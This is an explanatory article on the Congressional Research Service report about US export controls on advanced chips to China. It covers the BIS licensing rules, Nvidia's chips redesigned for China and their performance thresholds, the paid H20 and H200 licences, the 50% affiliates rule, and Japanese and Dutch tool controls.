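# The CRS Report "U.S. Export Controls and China: Advanced Semiconductors" (R48642)

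## The report and the export-control system it describes

*U.S. Export Controls and China: Advanced Semiconductors* is a short report to the United States Congress on how the US government restricts China's access to advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. Karen M. Sutter, a specialist in Asian trade and finance, wrote it for the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the nonpartisan research staff of Congress. CRS issued the report (R48642) on August 22, 2025, and updated it on September 19. Advanced chips supply the computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) and supercomputers, which both armed forces and businesses use. Export controls are a government's rules on which goods, software and know-how may leave the country and who may receive them.

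### CRS and its role

CRS began in 1914 as a reference unit inside the Library of Congress. For more than fifty years its staff mainly gathered facts and passed on other people's research. In 1970 Congress gave the unit its present name and told it to do more analysis of its own. It works only for Congress and serves every member and committee of both chambers, regardless of party. The Congressional Research Service (2011) explains that the separation of powers requires Congress to have its own source of research, because the executive branch knows far more than Congress does, and Congress could hardly oversee it while learning only what it chose to share. Export controls are an example. The agency that runs them has not issued its annual public reports on trade with China since 2022, and Sutter has to work largely from official notices, company statements and the press.

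CRS makes no policy recommendations, because a staff that serves both parties cannot easily take sides on the bills they fight over. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, requires it to help committees "without partisan bias" to judge whether a proposal is advisable, estimate its likely results and weigh the alternatives. Under the U.S. Code, the Librarian of Congress must also grant it "complete research independence". Sutter therefore writes in her last pages that Congress "could" or "might" do something, never that it should. Choosing which options to list still takes judgment. She reports the case for lifting the chip controls, but none of her options would lift them.

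### The August and September versions

The report had nine pages and one table in August. Version 6, the last of the September files, has 11 pages. It has an introduction and three parts, which cover US government actions, gaps and countermeasures, and issues for Congress. An appendix contains two tables, one with a timeline of US controls since 2022 and the other listing the chips that Nvidia, the leading US designer of AI chips, modified for China.

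Most of the text added in the update went into the part on gaps. Sutter added ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese memory-chip maker that could still buy US equipment and that the August version had not mentioned. Sutter also added a criminal investigation of the US toolmaker Applied Materials, a guilty plea by the US design-software company Cadence, and the conditions that Chinese antitrust officials set for Nvidia in 2020. The update recorded the US and Chinese measures of September 2025, but it also corrected omissions from the first version, such as the Applied Materials investigation, which the press had reported in 2023.

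The last part also changed between August and September. In August, Sutter suggested that Congress could require quarterly reports on export licensing. By September, a bill requiring annual reports had become law (P.L. 119-34), so she wrote instead about making regular use of those reports. She also added a reason for writing the existing chip rules into law, which is that it could counter pressure from China and from industry to weaken them. This makes the option more pointed, though she still does not recommend it.

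There is no sign of a later version. A copy of the CRS web page that Longterm Wiki saved on March 15, 2026, shows six numbered versions, three for each date. Version 4, also dated September 19, is nearly identical to Version 6. Sheng Lu Fashion's *CRS Reports on Trade Issues*, a running list last revised in July 2026, still gives the September date. Sutter has updated other papers, including the CRS brief *Section 301 and China* (2026), which covers older types of chips and which she revised in August 2026. R48642 therefore describes the controls as they stood in September 2025.

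### How the controls work

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules. An exporter has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. Any of these factors can make a licence necessary.

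BIS gives each kind of item on the Commerce Control List a classification number, often with technical limits such as a chip's computing power, and a reason for control. The reason and the destination together determine whether the exporter needs a licence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). An earlier Congressional Research Service brief by Sutter and Christopher A. Casey, *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022), reports that listed items made up $22.6 billion of the $124.6 billion in US exports to China in 2020, and that 97.9% of those items by value went without a licence.

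BIS uses the Entity List to control exports by recipient. The list names organisations that BIS has "reasonable cause to believe" are involved, or may become involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020). A committee of officials from several departments decides which organisations to add. A supplier to a listed firm may need a licence even for ordinary goods that are not on the Commerce Control List. Sutter and Casey think this requirement might explain why the value of licences that BIS reviewed for China rose from $6.9 billion in 2019 to $112 billion in 2020.

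The terms differ by listed firm, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judges each licence application by the review policy in that firm's entry. For Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a leading Chinese contract chipmaker, Sutter notes that the restrictions cover technology below 10 nanometres, while technology at 14 nanometres and above needs no licence. (Smaller numbers generally mean more advanced chips.) For the telecoms company Huawei, she writes that BIS restricts 5G technology but not 4G. The regulations are somewhat tighter than that suggests, because suppliers must still apply for a licence below the 5G level, and BIS reviews those applications case by case.

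Both lists rely largely on the foreign direct product rule to cover chips made in Taiwan or South Korea. The Federal Register (2022) notice on the rule's reorganisation explains that it is a set of rules BIS uses to decide whether a foreign-made item falls under US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out the tests. An item can qualify if its maker produced it directly from certain US technology or software, or if it came from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself a product of such technology. The relevant rule must also cover the item's destination, customer or intended use.

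TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, needs a US licence to make a chip for Huawei, even if no American company handles the chip. This is because TSMC uses equipment derived from US technology, and Huawei is on the Entity List with a marking that triggers the foreign direct product rule. BIS extended the rule in this way in 2020, but at first TSMC could still make similar chips for other Chinese customers. In October 2022, BIS added foreign direct product rules for advanced computing and supercomputers.

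BIS created the validated end user programme in 2007 so that exporters could ship designated items to pre-approved recipients in China under one general authorisation, without a separate licence each time. Sutter mistakenly describes the designated entities as exporters of the items in her main text, but correctly describes them as recipients in a footnote. A recipient that loses this status is not banned from receiving the items. BIS's removal of the Chinese plants of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix from the programme, effective December 31, 2025, meant that their suppliers would have to seek licences again.

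The outcome of an application depends on the review policy. According to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, BIS consults the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and must decide within 90 days or refer the case to the President. For advanced chips going to China, BIS applied a "presumption of denial". Officials told GAO that an applicant could overcome the presumption with enough justification and evidence. According to the CRS legal note, some lawyers regard the presumption as effectively a ban.

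The difference between a presumption of denial and a ban became important after Sutter's last update. On January 15, 2026, BIS began reviewing licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, subject to conditions. Exporters still needed a licence, but BIS no longer presumed it would refuse.

### Items, countries and named firms

Controlling an item for a whole country leaves different gaps from controlling sales to a named firm, and much of Sutter's criticism depends on this distinction. She writes that the way BIS targets its controls "has left gaps in controls and enabled corporate workarounds".

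High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to AI chips fast enough to keep them from sitting idle, shows how a country-wide control works. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that Chinese firms could buy this memory in huge volumes because earlier rules focused on processors. In December 2024, BIS restricted advanced versions for China as a whole. A buyer cannot avoid this kind of control by changing its name or owner. But BIS has to define the restricted item by technical limits, and a manufacturer can design a product just below those limits, as Nvidia did with its processors.

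A control on a named firm can cover almost anything the firm buys, including ordinary goods, but it applies only to listed firms. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government, reportedly after moving some research teams and design capabilities into it. BIS did not list Honor, and Honor resumed working with US and other foreign suppliers, although the technology had not changed.

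BIS can also control exports based on how they will be used. Since October 2022, exporters have needed licences for many items destined for Chinese supercomputers or advanced chip factories, including items that seem harmless in themselves. These controls depend on what the exporter knows, and Sutter points out that a "knowledge" standard limits companies' liability for how customers use their products. Chinese companies can also operate abroad, so in October 2023 BIS required licences worldwide for certain uses on behalf of companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.

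When Sutter describes part of the supply chain as still open to China, the reason may be that the item is uncontrolled, that the buyer is unlisted, or that BIS is granting licences. Closing the gap would take a different measure in each case.

### What the controls are for

According to Sutter, the controls are meant to keep advanced chips, and the ability to make them, from China; to preserve the US lead in chips, computing and AI; to slow China's development of rival capabilities, including in defence and intelligence; and to hinder its "military-civil fusion" policy, under which the armed forces draw on commercial technology. GAO recounts that US policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, set out a new policy of keeping as large a lead as possible.

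Practice has not always followed these aims. The law firm Miller & Chevalier observes in *BIS Export Controls* (2026) that in 2025 and early 2026 the government used the controls more as a foreign policy tool and less as one primarily for national security. Consistent with this, Sutter reports that BIS lifted licence requirements for chip design software in July 2025, after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for US firms.

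China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips before the controls began in 2018. In 2014 its government set out to build a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, with domestic production meeting 80% of Chinese demand. The controls may have given Chinese firms more reason to pursue that goal.

Before 2018, Sutter writes, US rules let companies across the supply chain sell widely in China. These sales earned the companies revenue and helped China build some competitive capabilities. The rules changed gradually, and until 2020 BIS still waived the licence requirement for many sensitive items if the buyer in China declared a civilian use.

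Sutter's main evidence is in a footnote on chipmaking tools. US exports of these machines to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021. She calls this a four-fold increase, but the 2021 figure is nearly five times the 2014 one. Exports then fell to $5.1 billion in 2022, $4.4 billion in 2023 and $4.2 billion in 2024.

The controls probably caused some of the 38% fall from the peak, but the first broad controls on tools came only in October 2022, too late to easily explain all of that year's drop. The figures also exclude US companies' machines that reach China through other countries. They are better evidence of how fast direct trade grew before the controls than of how much equipment China has gone without since.

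Sutter's timeline starts in October 2022. The first line below comes from the earlier history in her text and in the 2022 brief. The middle lines come from three sets of Bureau of Industry and Security rules: *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022); *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), with a companion rule on tools; and *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), with its additions to the Entity List.

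| Date | Main US actions |
|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act; BIS put Huawei and SMIC on the Entity List and extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei. |
| October 2022 | BIS controlled advanced chips, certain chipmaking tools, and items for Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip production. |
| October 2023 | BIS extended the controls to chips designed to fall just below the 2022 limits and revised the tool controls. |
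| December 2024 | BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory for all of China, widened its tool controls and added 140 entities to the Entity List. |
| 2025 | BIS issued and then rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, required and then granted licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, and listed 65 more Chinese entities. |

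## Nvidia's chips for China: thresholds, redesigns and paid licences

Nvidia has twice redesigned its AI chips to stay under US limits on sales to China, and both times BIS later restricted the redesigned chips. Sutter's Congressional Research Service report covers this history up to September 2025 in a text box and a short table. Since then, the US government has begun to license a much more powerful Nvidia chip for China in return for a payment.

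### The 2022 test and the A800

Under the October 2022 rule, exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China only if it reached thresholds for both computing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and these chips constantly share results, so a slow link between them slows the training.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the link condition at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting traffic in both directions, and the computing condition at a score of 4,800 or more. The score is the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, meaning the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. This puts chips that work with short and long numbers on one scale. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion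 at 16 bits both score 4,800.

Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Its data sheet (NVIDIA, 2021) lists a link speed of exactly 600 GB/s and 312 teraflops (trillion calculations per second) at 16 bits, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. BIS also controlled the newer and faster H100.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China whose link, according to Sutter, ran at 400 GB/s. The rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia did not have to reduce computing power as well. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its AI language model.

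CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* gives a lower link speed for the H800, 300 GB/s, but both figures are well under the limit. It finds two mistakes in the 2022 test. BIS underestimated how much a buyer could do with a larger number of weaker chips, and it relied too heavily on link speed, which a manufacturer could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. The point about adjustable links is doubtful, because the rule also covered chips "programmable to have" the restricted speed. A manufacturer could still have understated the speed, though, because BIS took it from the manufacturer's own manual or brochure.

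### The 2023 test

In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the test. It kept the computing score, under the name total processing performance (TPP), and added a second measure, performance density. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines them as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. The industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. An exporter can therefore multiply the teraflops on a data sheet by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

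Data sheets often give two speeds, and the higher one assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip zeros in a model. BIS uses the lower, "dense" speed. The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only logic dies with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area, so a manufacturer cannot lower the performance density by adding memory dies.

BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a chip has a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres, for a density of 6. If a manufacturer divided it into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 1,600. But each would also have a third of the area, so its density would still be 6 and BIS would still restrict it.

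For chips that companies design or market for data centres, the rule created two levels of control:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |
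| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |

A chip with a TPP of 1,600 is restricted only if its performance density is also high enough, so CSIS overstates the change when it describes it as a cut in the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600.

Because the rule no longer tested link speed, the slower links of the A800 and H800 no longer kept them outside the controls. The rule formally took effect on November 17, 2023, which matches the month in Sutter's table, although The Decoder reported that the government significantly accelerated the restrictions.

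### Why the H20 mattered

In November 2023 Nvidia announced three more chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* gives specifications from a reseller's listings, which are enough to work out how each chip met the export rules.

| Chip | Dense teraflops at 16 bits | TPP | Position under the 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Over 4,800, so restricted |
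| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Just under 2,400, with a density below 3.2 |
| L20 | 119.5 | 1,912 | Under 2,400, but needs a density below 3.2 |
| L2 | 96.5 | 1,544 | Under 1,600, so density does not matter |

The H20's density was about 2.9, according to Appuals' *NVIDIA Readies At Least 3 New Hopper AI GPUs*, citing the chip analysts SemiAnalysis. That implies a die of roughly 820 square millimetres. Sutter describes the H20 as a modified H100 with fewer cores, the units that do the calculations. Removing or disabling cores on a die of the same size lowers both TPP and density, so Nvidia could meet both limits with one change. The H20 did not even require advance notice to BIS.

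The H20 had less than half the A100's computing power, but it was good at inference, which means running a trained model to answer users. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory.

The H20 had 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and could read 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with about 2,040 for the best A100. If a model's weights fill 70 gigabytes, the H20 would need 17.5 milliseconds to read them once, which limits it to about 57 tokens per second for a single user. The A100 would need 34 milliseconds, which limits it to about 29 tokens per second despite its faster processors. Companies usually serve many users at once and can use each reading of the weights for all of them, so computing power matters more in practice than this example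 suggests.

Even so, SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent* reported that the H20 runs language models more than 20% faster than the H100. The H20 also benefited because BIS had just dropped its limit on link speed. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* lists the H20's link speed as 900 GB/s, more than twice the A800's and well above the old limit.

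BIS wrote the 2023 thresholds mainly with training in mind, aiming to cover chips that offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it already restricted. Neither of its two measures included memory, so a chip could score low on both and still be very useful for running a trained model.

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, criticised Nvidia's redesigns at a defence forum. She said that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI work in China, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The US government imposed controls on the H20 about 17 months later, under a new administration.

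### The H20 licence and its reversal

Sutter gives inconsistent dates for the first control on the H20. Her table lists it under May 2025, but her footnote cites an Nvidia filing to the US securities regulator dated April 9. April is correct. In May, Nvidia announced its next steps, including a research centre in Shanghai, and the table seems to have combined the two events.

According to Nvidia's filing, the government required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. This instruction to the company closed the gap in the 2023 test without changing the published thresholds.

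Sutter dates the reversal to July in her table and to August in her main text, probably because the companies learned in July that licences would come and BIS issued them in August. She cites press coverage from mid-July reporting that AMD, Nvidia's US rival, would resume sales of its own chip for China, the MI308. She also cites an August 8 *Financial Times* report that the government had licensed Nvidia's exports after its chief executive met President Trump.

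Two days later the *Financial Times* reported that, under the terms, Nvidia and AMD would pay the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. The chips still proved difficult to sell, because Chinese regulators raised security concerns about the H20 soon after its approval.

Nvidia was also preparing replacements based on Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H100's. Sutter describes the B30, which would use ordinary graphics memory instead of restricted high-bandwidth memory, and the B40, also known as the RTX Pro 6000D. Chinese regulators effectively blacklisted the B40 in September 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market* described a separate chip, the B30A, which would reportedly outperform the H100. During later trade negotiations with China, Trump refused to allow the B30A, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

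### Is the payment legal?

Sutter raises two possible legal problems with the 15% payment, without deciding either. Article I of the Constitution prohibits federal taxes on exports. It allows user fees, but a statute, 50 U.S.C. 4815(c), prohibits BIS from collecting fees for considering or issuing export licences, so the payment could be unlawful whether it is treated as a tax or a fee.

A 15% share of revenue would be hard to defend as a user fee. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo, which was a poor measure of the port services an exporter used. Revenue is an equally poor measure of what it costs to process a licence.

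The government could reply that the companies agreed to pay, but this argument is weak because a company that cannot sell without a licence has little choice about the terms. The government has a stronger argument for chips that never enter the United States, since the Constitution protects goods "exported from any State" and Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. A court might never decide the question, because the companies with the clearest grounds to sue wanted the licences.

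In late August 2025, Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet published a regulation implementing the 15% arrangement. The government used a different method for the next chip.

### The H200 and the 25% payment

In December 2025 Trump approved exports of the H200 to China with a 25% surcharge, according to TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025). Nvidia had not redesigned this chip to fit under any export limit. The H200 has the same logic die as the H100 but more and better memory, which IFP says makes it superior for running models.

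NVIDIA's specifications list the H200 at 1,979 teraflops for 16-bit operations with sparsity. Its dense speed is half that, about 990 teraflops, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 15,800. That is more than three times the 4,800 limit, almost ten times the lowest threshold of 1,600, and about 6.7 times the H20's TPP. TechInsights puts the gap between the H200 and the H20 at 13 times, but it compares the H200's speed with sparsity to the H20's speed without it.

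The case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026 applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200, with a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, is well within both limits. Unlike the 2023 test, these criteria include memory bandwidth, but they admit a chip far better than the H20 on both measures. BIS also requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they go to China, and it limits shipments of a product to China to half of what the company supplies to US customers.

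The testing requirement also allowed the government to collect the 25%. On January 14, 2026, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, including the H200, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on imports for national security reasons. Chips from Taiwan that enter the United States for testing count as imports, so the government can charge the tariff before they continue to China.

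This arrangement avoids both of Sutter's objections in their most direct form, because the Constitution allows duties on imports and a tariff is not a licence fee. A challenger could still argue that the tariff works as an export tax on the chips bound for China, since it exempts chips for US data centres and several other domestic uses. Chinese buyers could end up paying most of the surcharge. TechInsights expected supply to be so tight that Nvidia might raise its prices enough to cover it.

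### What the licence records show

BIS normally has to keep licensing information confidential. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his authority under the Export Control Reform Act to publish records of license applications for Nvidia and AMD chips. The committee's press release, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. It also alleges that Nvidia proposed to rely on possible fronts for chip smuggling in some sales, but does not name them.

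The records cover December 2025 to May 2026. According to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for 272,000 chips, or about 31% of the total. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have links to the Chinese military. That list is separate from the Entity List, and being on it did not prevent BIS from approving the sales.

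BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that companies asked for. The rest may be in applications that BIS refused, has not yet decided, or returned without a decision. The total of 879,000 chips is a poor guide to computing power because it combines chips of very different strength from two companies. If all of them were H200s, they would have the processing performance of almost 5.9 million H20s.

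An approval also doesn't mean that a chip reached China. The buyer has to place an order, the manufacturer has to have chips to spare, and the Chinese authorities have to allow the purchase. TechInsights estimated Chinese demand for the H200 at $40–50 billion if supply were unlimited, but warned that China would compete with Nvidia's existing customers for the same chips. Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20 even though it also had a US licence. The committee's figure is therefore an upper limit on legal deliveries under those approvals, and the real number could be much lower.

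## Chipmaking: unlisted firms, tools and the Dutch and Japanese controls

Limits on Nvidia's sales matter less if Chinese plants can make comparable chips, so the United States also restricts chipmaking machines. Sutter's main criticism in her Congressional Research Service report is that BIS aims its controls at particular firms and technology levels, and so misses others that do similar work. Some of her examples involve firms the rules did not cover, but others involve US suppliers that broke the rules or were suspected of doing so.

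### Firms the Entity List missed

Honor, the phone business that Huawei sold in November 2020, escaped the controls because its owner changed. By June 2021 it was launching phones with chips from Qualcomm, a US company.

Sutter cites experts who say that Huawei made its Ascend AI chips at Chinese plants that BIS had been told about but did not list. Chris McGuire (2025) adds in *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, that some unlisted Huawei plants are across the street from listed ones. McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department and now argues for tighter ones, also names new plants of the chipmaker SMIC that officially work at 28 nanometres but that he believes are developing more advanced production. He does not set out his evidence for each plant.

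The memory maker CXMT, which Sutter misprints as "CXMC", leads China's effort to make high-bandwidth memory. She writes that it can buy US chipmaking tools because it is unlisted, but US suppliers still need a licence for tools they know will be used to make advanced memory, and US citizens and companies may not support that work. However, CXMT reportedly recalculated its chips' features so that they fell below the 2022 limits. A sale's legality can therefore depend on a measurement that the buyer supplies. If BIS listed CXMT, suppliers would need a licence whatever the measurement.

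According to CSIS, BIS left CXMT off the list in December 2024 because toolmakers found its business too attractive to give up. CXMT's capacity reportedly grew from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024. (A wafer is the silicon disc on which a plant makes many chips at once.) CSIS also cites an unconfirmed press report that the Japanese government argued forcefully against listing CXMT. CXMT was still unlisted in November 2025, according to McGuire.

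BIS let AMEC, a leading Chinese toolmaker, remain a validated end user until December 2024. Suppliers could therefore ship it designated items without separate licences, even as it was helping China to replace foreign machines.

Two of Sutter's cases concern US companies. Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales of chip design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology between 2015 and 2021. Sutter puts the penalties at about $213 million, but the Justice Department announcement she cites has "over $140 million" in its title, probably because the criminal and civil settlements partly offset each other. The department had also been investigating Applied Materials since 2022 over possible sales to SMIC through a South Korean subsidiary, and the case was still open when Sutter updated her report. A longer Entity List would not have helped in either case, because BIS had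 listed the university in 2015 and SMIC in 2020.

### The 50% ownership rule

Sutter mentions in a footnote that BIS was reportedly preparing to extend the Entity List to subsidiaries. The rule took effect on September 29, 2025, ten days after she updated the report.

Until then the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had asked whether a company was "legally distinct" from a listed one. A branch of a listed firm fell under the restrictions even if it used another name, but a separately incorporated subsidiary did not unless BIS listed it too. The bureau's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) explains that listed firms could set up new companies faster than BIS could list them, since each addition needed its own rule.

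Under the new test, the restrictions apply automatically to any foreign company in which listed firms own at least 50%. BIS adds their stakes together, so a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 20% by another is covered. Indirect ownership also counts. If a listed firm owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C, the restrictions apply to C. When the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply.

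The rule shifts much of the work from BIS to exporters. They must now find out who owns a customer as well as check its name against a list, and they can be liable even for an honest mistake. If they cannot establish the ownership, they must resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or find an exception. BIS borrowed the 50% test from the Treasury's financial sanctions, so many exporters already had some practice with it.

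The rule would close only some of the gaps that Sutter describes. It would cover the Huawei and SMIC plants in which listed firms hold half the shares. It would not have covered Honor, because Huawei sold the business, and it would not cover CXMT unless listed firms own half of it. BIS treats a large minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign that calls for more checks, but the restrictions would not apply automatically.

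The rule was in force for only six weeks before the Federal Register (2025) notice suspended it for one year from November 10, 2025. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion*, China agreed in exchange to suspend its new export controls on rare earths. BIS estimated that the suspension would spare exporters 245 licence applications, but this number is a poor measure of the rule's reach, because a supplier that expects a refusal may drop the customer instead of applying.

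In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the suspension by two months, to January 10, 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce. The old test still applies, as it did when Sutter wrote, but the rule will return when the suspension ends unless BIS extends the suspension again.

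### The December 2024 rules

The largest recent change to the chipmaking controls came in December 2024, and Sutter covers it in a few lines. It added controls on 24 types of chipmaking tools, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024).

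The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls memory stacks by their bandwidth density, which is bandwidth divided by area. A supplier needs a licence to send a stack to China if its density is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and BIS says that every stack then in production exceeded this. As with processors, measuring density stops buyers from avoiding the control by using more, smaller units. CSIS gives the threshold as 3.3, which appears to be the upper limit of a licence exception for older memory. For example, a stack of 100 square millimetres with a bandwidth of 250 gigabytes per second has a density of 2.5, so a supplier might be able to use the exception if it sells directly to the final user and the memory does not go into AI chips. At 400 gigabytes per second the density is 4, and the supplier would need a licence that BIS presumes it will refuse.

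BIS set its threshold for restricting memory chips to exclude ordinary DRAM, the main working memory in computers, although Sutter lists it alongside high-bandwidth memory as restricted for all of China. BIS instead restricted equipment for making advanced DRAM. The rule also exempts memory already packaged with a processor, which is why Nvidia's H20 stayed legal even though it contained a type of memory that Chinese chipmakers could no longer buy separately.

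BIS sorts tools into two groups. The first is machines that are useful only for advanced chips, which BIS restricts for all of China. The December rules added to this group some of the equipment that makes the vertical connections in stacked memory. The second is "node-agnostic" machines, which can make both old and new chips and which BIS restricts only for certain plants and uses. Some of the additions to this second group make it harder to do multipatterning, in which a plant prints one layer of a chip in several passes to get finer detail than the machine could produce in one. SMIC relies on this technique to make 7-nanometre chips without the most advanced printing machines.

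BIS then extended both sets of controls to tools from other countries through two new foreign direct product rules. It had found that Chinese firms kept buying restricted types of tool from plants outside the United States, and McGuire says the sellers included US companies' overseas subsidiaries. Under the new rules, a foreign tool can need a US licence if it contains even one chip made with US equipment. BIS presumes that every chip meets this test, and practically every modern tool contains chips. The controls therefore still apply if a US company builds a machine in Malaysia and sells it to China through a Malaysian distributor.

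One of the two rules covers advanced tools going anywhere in China. The other covers a longer list of tools but applies only to 16 marked entities on the Entity List. Nine of these were new to the list and seven were already on it, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce significantly expands controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items* (2024). BIS added 140 entities to the list in all, mostly Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries, to cut off their supply of foreign parts for their machines.

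The exemption for allies is wider than Sutter suggests when she writes that BIS exempted countries that "align with U.S. policies". The rule names 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, whose exports are generally exempt whether or not their controls match the American ones. BIS reasoned that these governments have the legal power to control the important tools. Countries outside the 33, including South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel, can get a similar exemption for advanced tools by adopting equivalent controls.

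The package had its own weaknesses. Reuters reported in July 2024 that memory controls were likely, and Chinese firms were stockpiling by early August, four months before BIS acted. BIS also created an exception for less advanced tools and applied it to XMC, a subsidiary of the listed memory maker YMTC. CSIS describes XMC as Huawei's main partner for making high-bandwidth memory, so the exception made it easier to equip a plant that could replace the memory imports the package cut off.

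BIS treated foreign-owned plants in China more leniently. It presumes approval for memory exports to companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix, which are headquartered outside China and other restricted countries. But the two firms' Chinese plants lost validated end user status at the end of 2025. Since then, the terms of their tool licences have mattered a great deal, because a plant needs spare parts to keep running and new machines to keep up with competitors.

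### What Japan and the Netherlands restrict

Five companies sell 80–85% of the world's chipmaking tools. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research are American, ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. Sutter notes that the US government negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands and that differences remain, but she does not say what they are.

Since 2019, the Netherlands has blocked sales to China of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits and which no other company makes. Japan brought in broader controls in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September. According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, in late 2023 Japan required licences for 23 types of technology and the Netherlands for a small number of products. Neither government named China as a country of concern, and Japan had no equivalent of the Entity List.

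By November 2025 the allied lists of tools restricted for all of China largely matched the American one, according to McGuire. His account of the other rules shows much larger differences:

| Subject | United States | Japan and the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for advanced Chinese plants | No US tools, including older types | Only certain advanced tools restricted |
| Servicing machines in those plants | US persons may not do it | Largely unrestricted, with staff on site |
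| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Blocked for most, through the Entity List | Restricted only if specially designed for a tool controlled for all of China |

Servicing may be the most important of these. Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance, and McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its deep ultraviolet machines running without ASML. SMIC uses these machines, which are a step less advanced than extreme ultraviolet ones, to make its 7-nanometre chips. The US and allied lists both leave some of them free of countrywide restrictions on China. China bought 90 in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

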